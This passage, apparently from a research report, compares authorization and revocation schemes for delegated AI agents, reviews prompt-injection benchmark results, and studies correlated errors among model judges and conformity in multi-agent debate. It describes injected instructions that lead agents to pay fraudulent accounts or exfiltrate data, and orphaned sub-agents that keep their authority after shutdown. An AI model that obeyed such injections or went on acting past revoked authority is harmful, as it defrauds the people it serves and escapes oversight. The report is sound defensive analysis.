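| | AgentCap | Bounded Agents | Agent Identity Protocol |
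|---|---|---|---|
| What the credential binds | One action on one resource, for one agent, session and stated purpose, with an expiry time and a number of calls | A session's resources, action types, data classes, forbidden combinations, budgets and intended task | A chain of signed grants, with permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a reason for each handoff |
| How delegation narrows it | Same action and resource, with no more calls or time and fewer further handoffs | Software combines the parent's scope with the sub-agent's role | Each new grant must be a subset of the one before |
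| What software checks at each action | Signatures, agent, action, resource, expiry, revocation and calls left | Identity, scope and earlier actions, task context, approval, logging, and fit with the intended task | Signatures, tool, length of chain and expiry |
| Added delay | Under 0.2 ms for each operation | 0.24 ms or less for 99% of checks | About 0.2 ms per tool call |

The delays are tiny compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. In ten test runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prakash's protocol took an average of 2.35 ms out of 2.75 seconds. These figures come from single machines, and getting a decision from a remote server would take longer.

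AgentCap also checks where important values came from. A company can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive, and AgentCap then refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted content such as an email. This would stop a payment to the fraudulent account number in the invoice example, even if the payment agent had every permission it needed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the general idea as checking two graphs when an agent acts. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where the information behind the action came from.

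Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which planted instructions try to make an agent misuse its tools.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

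The agents also completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others exploited values the policy had not marked as sensitive or sources it had not marked as untrusted. The researchers ran each test once, and the benchmarks mostly concern one agent using tools. Delegation was tested much less, only in hand-built scenarios, where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

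A mistaken refusal by AgentCap can also restrict an agent for a long time. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default, and multiplies the score by 0.7 after each refusal. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One mistaken refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and at the default rate of recovery the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

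Muruaga proves a property called Blast Radius Monotonicity, which states that the set of resources an agent could affect never grows from one step of the delegation chain to the next. This holds if scopes combine as above, budget ceilings never rise, and each agent starts with its parent's spending already counted against its budget. The software must also assess the potential damage to each resource consistently. Under these assumptions, an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach no more than the sub-agent's parent could.

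A chain in which every agent passes on all of its authority satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks. It also applies to a single chain, so it doesn't by itself prevent two sub-agents of the same parent from each spending the full remaining budget. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with two to eight handoffs each, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them.

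To test Bounded Agents against a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have been tricked. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for deletions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for alterations.

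This protection reduced useful work more than AgentCap's did. In a separate test with planted instructions, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval. A real person would take time to answer and might approve an attack.

Prakash reports that the Agent Identity Protocol rejected all 600 attacks, which were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. A fixed check should give the same answer every time, so this is closer to passing six tests. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed handoffs with no stated reason and delegation beyond the permitted number of steps. Prakash did not test the protocol in a working business.

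None of the three systems fully enforces the $2,000 limit on its own. AgentCap's budget counts calls, not dollars, and Muruaga relies on other software to check individual values such as amounts. The Agent Identity Protocol's token can state a $2,000 ceiling, but the protocol doesn't track spending, so an agent could use the token for two payments of $1,800. A company would also need a program like ScopeGate to check the values in each payment request. A narrowed token could securely carry the user's limit to that program.

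The payment service must also reject any request without a valid token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the servers authenticated the agents that called them. The standard has since added OAuth as an option.

### When authority changes during a task

Suppose the user approves the payment at 9:00 and learns at 9:20 that the goods never arrived. The payment agent's token is valid until noon, so if the software checked the agent's authority only at the start of the task, the payment will still go ahead. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They also want a change in permissions to interrupt agents already working.

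A service that validates a token using only the token's contents cannot detect that the user has cancelled it. Subramanian and Sengupta would have the service check with another server whether the token is still valid, and they consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases. The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour. If a token lasts an hour and the user cancels the task after ten minutes, an agent could keep using the token for another fifty. That may be acceptable for reading a catalogue, but an online check is worth a short delay before a bank transfer.

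*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) goes further and treats delegation as a condition that software evaluates at each request, such as "only from inside the company's network". The software checks a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, so a change to the graph can take effect at the next request without anyone revoking a token. But the software depends on the graph being available and up to date.

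When a user withdraws a grant, every grant derived from it should fail too. AgentCap does this by checking each token in the chain for revocation, from the acting agent's token back to the original. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, the user can stop all the booking agents by revoking the coordinator's token, provided that the booking services check the whole chain.

Revocation is more complicated when an agent works for several people. If two departments use the same payment agent, cancelling one department's task should not stop the other's. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link between two parties and keeps an agent active if another valid chain of authority still reaches it.

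Software that revokes several links at once must calculate their combined effect. Suppose two managers have each authorised a payment agent to act on an invoice, and either approval is enough. Revoking only one manager's grant leaves the agent authorised by the other. Software that evaluated each revocation separately would therefore let the agent continue, even though both managers had withdrawn their approval.

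### Stopping work that is already under way

An agent can also leave behind work that no longer needs its token. Suppose the payment agent schedules a bank transfer for 5 p.m., and the user then cancels the task. Even if the company stops the agent and revokes its token, the bank could still make the transfer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful shutdown don't prove that the work has stopped. A service that acknowledges a cancellation may only have received the request. Ending a program doesn't cancel jobs it left in a queue, and revoking one token may not affect others derived from it.

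Their protocol stops the work in four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the user's grant, so nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Each service that could carry out an action sets up a "fence", after which it refuses anything that depends on the retired grant.
3. The services account for every message that was travelling between them, because a request could otherwise arrive after both sides had reported that nothing was left.
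4. A coordinator reports that the work has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. It never treats a service's silence as success.

When one grant of authority ends, an agent that other people have also authorised can continue working for them, but the software has to attach that work explicitly to one of their grants. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the authority that ended while appearing to act under a valid grant.

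In tests, an action scheduled earlier was still accepted in two runs with only a cancellation and in one that only retired the grant. It was rejected in two runs that also had fences, in a run with a restart, and in one involving an outdated process. The 17 tests used no real outside services, so they show that the logic works but not how banks or other companies would behave. If a service offers no way to query, block or expire its pending work, there is no basis for reporting that everything has stopped. The protocol also can't recover money that left before the fence was in place.

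Sub-agents cause a similar problem when they keep working after their orchestrator has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to stop. In a longer chain, each sub-agent would pass the signal on. This works for an orderly shutdown, but an orchestrator that crashes may never send the signal.

A time limit covers that case, because an orphaned sub-agent shuts down when its time runs out. Reid and colleagues also suggest caps on the number of sub-agents, how often they call services and the resources they use. These caps limit the cost of any sub-agents that keep running. The system should stop the sub-agent and revoke its permissions, because a running sub-agent costs money even without permissions, and its token can stay valid after it stops.

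Heartbeats can shorten the time that orphaned sub-agents keep their authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which sub-agents keep their credentials only while their parent regularly proves that it is still running. If a proof were due every minute, an orphan would lose its authority in a little over a minute. But a short network fault could also stop honest agents halfway through a job, so the interval should depend on how much damage an orphan could do.

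South notes that long tasks can outlast an agent's time-limited tokens, so agents need a secure way to renew their tokens. Renewal should require that the original grant is still in force, since otherwise an orphaned agent could keep renewing its own token indefinitely.

### When every token is valid and the action is still wrong

Narrowing limits how much authority an agent passes on, but it doesn't ensure that the limits are right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that some systems let a model select the permissions for a task and then use cryptography to prevent later agents from widening them. The cryptography enforces those permissions even if the model chose them badly. For example, an intake agent that misreads $1,260 as $1,620 can issue a properly narrowed token for the wrong amount.

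A model can also set limits that are too tight. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared two authorisation systems: AgentCap, with rules people had written in advance, and Progent, with rules GPT-4o wrote during each task. Both let through about the same share of attacks, but agents using Progent completed 59.6% of their tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap. GPT-4o had often restricted values to those it had predicted from the task description, which blocked legitimate actions. Muruaga tested Progent with rules written by people and found that it preserved about as much useful work as Bounded Agents. This suggests that it matters who writes the rules, but the two tests used different models, so they don't prove it.

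People also have trouble setting limits in advance, because an agent often discovers what access it needs only after it starts. Broad permissions leave more room for misuse, but if they are too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more.

Actions that are each permitted can also do harm when one agent combines them. An agent may need to read confidential files for one part of a job and send email for another, and together these permissions let it leak the files. Under Muruaga's second theorem, Composition Soundness, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome if three conditions hold. The conditions are that every harmful outcome requires some pair of action types, that the list of forbidden combinations includes at least one such pair for each outcome, and that the software decides on requests one at a time.

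The guarantee depends on the list being complete. With a complete list, Bounded Agents blocked all 544 data-theft attempts in InjecAgent. After Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The software also doesn't keep its record of earlier actions when a session ends, so an attacker who read a file in one session and sent it in another wasn't blocked. Some jobs legitimately require a forbidden pair. Muruaga lets the user's declared task make an exception for these, but an attacker can then use the same pair during that task.

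The hardest case is a single permitted action that doesn't serve the user's purpose. Bounded Agents let through 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm attacks, mostly because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. In the test with inserted tool calls, 18 attacks succeeded, 14 of them because the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. In most of those 14, the attacker added a calendar event during a task that also involved creating or changing something.

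Requiring agents to state a purpose helps only a little. AgentCap accepts only purposes from an approved list, but the model selects the purpose, so a deceived model can give an approved one for a harmful payment. The Agent Identity Protocol requires a reason for each handoff, which helps auditors, but its software checks only that the field is not empty.

These checks would also pass the old invoice that the supplier resends under a new number. A properly narrowed token would allow the supplier, account and amount, so the company would pay twice unless somebody found the earlier payment in the accounts.

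## Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

To avoid paying the same invoice twice, a company could ask five reviewer agents, separately, whether an invoice is new. If all five say yes, the company may feel almost certain that it is safe to pay. That confidence is justified only if the agents tend to make mistakes on different invoices.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and five reviewers

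The mathematical case for asking several reviewers dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. The theorem applies when a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote and every voter has the same probability p of being right. The votes must also be independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The group's chance of reaching the right answer rises toward 100% as it grows if p is above one half, but falls if p is below one half.

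Suppose that each of five independent reviewers is right 80% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.) The majority is right if at least three reviewers are:

P(5 right) = 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

P(4 right) = 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096

P(3 right) = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048

The total is 0.942, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. All five are wrong only 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵).

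Now suppose that half the time all five reviewers share a single judgement, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal that they sometimes share a judgement.

| | Independent | Half shared | Calculation for half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 94.2% | 87.1% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942 |
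| All five right | 32.8% | 56.4% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.328 |
| All five wrong | 0.032% | 10.0% | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 |
| Right, if all five agree | 99.9% | 84.9% | 0.564 ÷ (0.564 + 0.100) |

The reviewers are now unanimous twice as often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A unanimous verdict is only slightly more reliable than a single reviewer, who is right 80% of the time. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help much, because the shared judgement is wrong in 10% of all cases, so the majority can never be right more than 90% of the time.

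Reviewers who average 80% accuracy can still all do badly on one type of case. If each reviewer wrongly approves resubmitted invoices more than half the time, each extra pair of reviewers makes a second payment more likely.

### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 models. Their main data came from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

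On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%. That is further above chance than Helm's 60%, because most of its questions had ten options and random picks among the wrong ones would match only 12.7% of the time.

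Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. The cause matters less to a company counting votes, since a tempting wrong answer gets several votes either way.

The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the company needs to know how often they are wrong about the same invoices.

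Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair predicted matching errors. On Hugging Face, the errors of two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, compared with 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more matching errors, even after the researchers accounted for the company. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points, with a further increase when both models were accurate. Someone who picks the two best models may therefore be picking two that make the same mistakes.

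Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Measures of agreement between models need to correct for accuracy, because good models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. A corrected score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Researchers studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and the more capable models still had higher scores.

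### Newer models

Work from 2026 finds correlated errors in newer models too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. A correlation of 0 means that two models' mistakes coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions.

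Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions when they were multiple-choice, but no model correctly answered 10 of them once Chen removed the options. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often every model in a group fails at the kind of open-ended work that agents do.

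In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but the paper gives a usual range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

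A second model can still expose many of the first one's confident errors, at least when the second is much larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because the 9.6% is a share of all these questions, including those Llama got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong.

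The 2026 studies show that newer models still share errors, but none of them repeats Kim and colleagues' measurement on the same questions, so they can't show whether the errors have become more or less alike.

### Judges that share the errors they should catch

When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same error itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as right. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

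If a reviewer agent and a ledger agent both overlook resubmitted invoices, the reviewer would rate the ledger agent highly. The company's monitoring would then show that the ledger agent was working well.

Goel and colleagues had language models judge whether written answers were correct without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They did not alter any model's similarity to its judge, so the results don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

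Models used as a panel of judges also tend to be wrong on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

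Kohli summarised the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. The five reviewers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 1.7 votes.

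Kohli estimated that only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved came from sentence pairs that any group would find hard or unclear. A finer measure of difficulty raised this to 13.5%. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth just 2.67 votes. Panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar tests, so people share errors too, but less than the models did.

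In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of openly available models judge the same claims. Of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted, between 8% and 37% were false on three datasets that involved reading a text, compared with under 3% on simple factual statements.

Researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. A company could ask its reviewers whether an invoice is new and, in a separate session, whether the company has already paid it. In the researchers' tests, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't detect errors when a model's answers to the two questions are consistent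 but wrong.

### How much independence a second provider buys

The usual remedy is to use models from different developers. This reduces correlation, but usually only slightly. In the table, a family means one developer's line of models.

| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier mixture | 0.53 | 0.46 |
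| Chen, harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Under Kohli's formula, nine judges would count as 2.0 independent votes if every pair were as similar as two judges from the same family, and as 2.2 if every pair were only as similar as two judges from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues found the largest reduction in correlation, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. For this comparison they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of probe, different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The reason lies in the formula for shared errors:

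shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two reviewers accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance. Changing providers reduces only the second term.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most when they came from a different model family than the solver, and that this benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Mixing families may have helped more in their study than in Gorbett and colleagues' because the tasks differed. A verifier from the solver's own family was often checking the kind of mistake it makes itself, whereas Gorbett and colleagues' models judged claims that neither had written. A model from a second provider may therefore help more when it checks another agent's work than when both agents examine the same outside document,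 such as a supplier's invoice.

### What a weaker reviewer costs

Adding a provider often means adding a weaker model, and the lower accuracy can outweigh the gain in independence. Suppose a reviewer accepts 10% of false claims. A second reviewer from the same family also accepts 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first reviewer's. A reviewer from another family accepts 20%, and the correlation is 0.35. By the formula above, the same-family pair would let through 4.8% of false claims and the mixed pair 6.2%.

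A majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone, even when the reviewers are fully independent. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 65% of the time, the majority is right only 83% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the strong one. Chen found that, across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a simple vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder benchmark and 2 points less accurate on the easier mixture.

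Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 points on one test and trailed it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three others. In the Colombian law study, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. But a company has to know which model is best before it can rely on that model alone. On Kohli's main test, the nine judges averaged about 67.5% individually and the panel scored 72.0%, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

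Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared answers from three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average.

Weaker models are also poor checkers of difficult work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in advanced mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify those made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking answers from other families. Both results suggest that a second reviewer should be strong as well as different, which leaves few models to choose from.

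### Why different names and prompts don't establish independence

In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from two different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than that between the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

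Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suspect that developers' training data, architectures and methods have converged, and that some developers may have trained their models on the outputs of other developers' models. They looked for a better predictor of shared errors than the provider's name. Using 38 models from 20 providers, they measured how well two models' replies to the same 100 open-ended prompts compressed together, adjusting for length and the characters used. Replies with a similar structure compress better together. Models whose replies were less similar by this measure chose the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

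The researchers then used this measure to select groups of five models. Under majority vote, those groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of similar ability.

Giving reviewers different instructions is easier than finding different models, but there is little evidence that it makes their errors independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left Kohli's panel of nine judges worth between 2.15 and 2.17 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. However, Kohli gave all nine judges the same new prompt each time and did not test giving each judge a different one.

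In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people wrote their own prompts and asked older OpenAI models each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of these questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tried the question, whatever prompt they had written, though only two or three people tried each question on average. Still, a company that runs one model as five agents with different job titles should expect the agents to share many of the same errors.

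Reviewers can also make the same error because they rely on the same source. If five unrelated models all read an intake agent's summary that wrongly describes a resubmitted invoice as new, they may all approve the invoice even if they have no weakness in common. Giving one of them access to the payment records would probably help more than adding a sixth model that reads the same summary.

The company can measure how reliable its reviewers' agreement is by mixing invoices it has already paid into the queue and counting how often all the reviewers wrongly accept the same one. It needs to count this directly because Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often three or more fail together. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on those correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 7 of the 330 problems, but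 they did so on 17.

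## How discussion pulls agents towards a wrong answer

So far, the five reviewer agents have judged each invoice without consulting each other. A company could also let them discuss it, so that a reviewer that has found an earlier payment can tell the others. Discussion sometimes spreads the right answer this way, but it can also persuade agents that were right to join a wrong majority.

### A debate, round by round

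Researchers call this kind of discussion multi-agent debate. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, used a common version with three agents:

1. In round 0, each agent answers the question alone.
2. In round 1, each agent reads the others' answers and answers again.
3. Rounds 2 and 3 repeat this with the latest answers.
4. The majority answer after round 3 becomes the group's answer.

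Suppose one reviewer has noticed an earlier payment and thinks the invoice is a duplicate, while the other four call it new. In round 1 that reviewer changes its answer, making the vote unanimous. The vote doesn't show why the reviewer changed. Another agent may have given it a good argument, for example that the earlier payment was for a different order. The reviewer may have given way because four agents disagreed with it, or because one of them claimed to be an expert. Or it may have been so unsure that it would have changed its answer if somebody had just asked again.

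### Changes that need no peer

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these reasons by testing five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever the copies disagreed in round 0, each one answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. This produced 5,200 cases from 1,040 questions.

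| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held firm in both those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When agents reconsidered alone, they changed their answer in 37% of cases. Agents that saw the others' answers changed their own in 2,436 cases, but in 55% of those cases the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without the solitary condition, many of these changes would have looked like effects of the debate.

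Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the agent held firm alone and then adopted a peer's answer:

conformity rate = 960 ÷ (5,200 − 1,923) = 29.3%

Other researchers can't subtract a standard amount of instability from their own results, because the amount varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same exam questions, 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents and 74% of Qwen3-Plus agents changed their answers without any discussion. On a harder science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The exam rates come only from questions on which the copies had already disagreed, where answers are probably less stable than usual.

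### The speaker and the statement

An agent that adopts a peer's answer may be responding to the peer, or only to a sentence in its input that states an answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the speaker. They gave six small open-weight models questions from seven datasets. After a model answered, they inserted lines of text and asked again. In the main conditions, six lines all asserted the wrong option that the model had rated most likely.

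| Text inserted between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from named peers who sounded fairly sure | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the statement to ordinary people did not raise the rate above 66.5%, which Hu and Qu call a speaker-free floor. Attributing it to an expert panel raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points, but by only 2.1 in a test on two of the models where the answer options were hidden. Gong and colleagues had similarly found that relabelling a teammate's message made little difference to how often models gave up correct answers.

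The models' responses depended on what the inserted lines said. When the lines asserted an option that did not exist, the rate fell to 15.2%. The way the lines were introduced also made a difference. In a separate test, two of the models abandoned 97% of their correct answers after a bare assertion, and still abandoned 52% when a short introduction called the same lines an unrelated random string.

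Hu and Qu also argue that models can mistake repetition for a majority. In another test on the same two models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, six identical lines overturned 74.7%, and six named speakers overturned 62.7%. This shows that a count of agreeing statements is poor evidence of a real majority. But six copies overturned fewer answers than one, so the bare statement, rather than its repetition, seems to have changed the models' answers.

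So if the invoice reviewers' shared instructions describe the invoice as new, that description could influence each reviewer as much as the other reviewers do. The size of the effect may differ in stronger models, since the largest one tested had only nine billion parameters.

### Good arguments and plausible ones

Debate is meant to improve answers by letting the better arguments win, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment reasoning did help slightly. Across all 5,200 cases, 45.9% of answers were right when agents read the others' reasoning, compared with 44.5% when they saw only the others' answers. But reasoning also misled some agents. Of the 487 that kept their answers when shown only the others' answers but changed them after reading the reasoning, 146 were corrected and 166 were misled. This comparison is a harsh test of reasoning because these agents were the hardest to persuade.

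A plausible argument can make an agent more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, with a single peer giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no argument, and in 87% when the peer added a plausible one. Adding an argument also raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with the answer alone, adding generic text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing raised GPT-4o's rate to 78% and lowered DeepSeek's to 12%. The messages with arguments were also longer, which may account for part of the difference.

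An agent can learn the right answer from its peers only if at least one of them has it. Of the agents that were wrong and held firm alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a majority that was correct. Hao and colleagues then built groups of four peers with known answers. The agents reached the right answer 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone reviewer that had found the earlier payment would therefore probably fail to persuade the others unless it could show them the record.

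### How often debate repairs an answer and how often it destroys one

Li and colleagues call it a collapse when a group starts with a correct majority and ends with a wrong one, and a correction when the reverse happens. Overall accuracy can hide both because they offset each other. In one run of 200 questions with three copies of GLM-4.6, six correct majorities collapsed and debate corrected five wrong ones, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%.

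The researchers recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one model. The 6,525 debates between models that they ran themselves produced 251 collapses and 804 corrections, so debate fixed more than three times as many answers as it made wrong.

The risk varied greatly between models. Debate overturned 2.2% of correct majorities for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 5% and 48% for six Qwen models. Sonnet and Llama revised their answers at almost the same rate, so counting revisions would not have shown that Llama was about four times as likely to lose a correct majority.

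About 59% of collapses began in round 1, which suggests stopping debates early. Li and colleagues replayed the saved debates as if every group had kept its original majority answer. This would have prevented all 251 collapses but lost all 804 corrections, so it would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as harmful as a missed correction.

That is possible with invoices, because paying a bill twice may cost much more than holding a legitimate one for a day. But a collapse could cause either mistake, depending on which answer was right. The company would need to count debates that led to a double payment separately from those that led to a delay.

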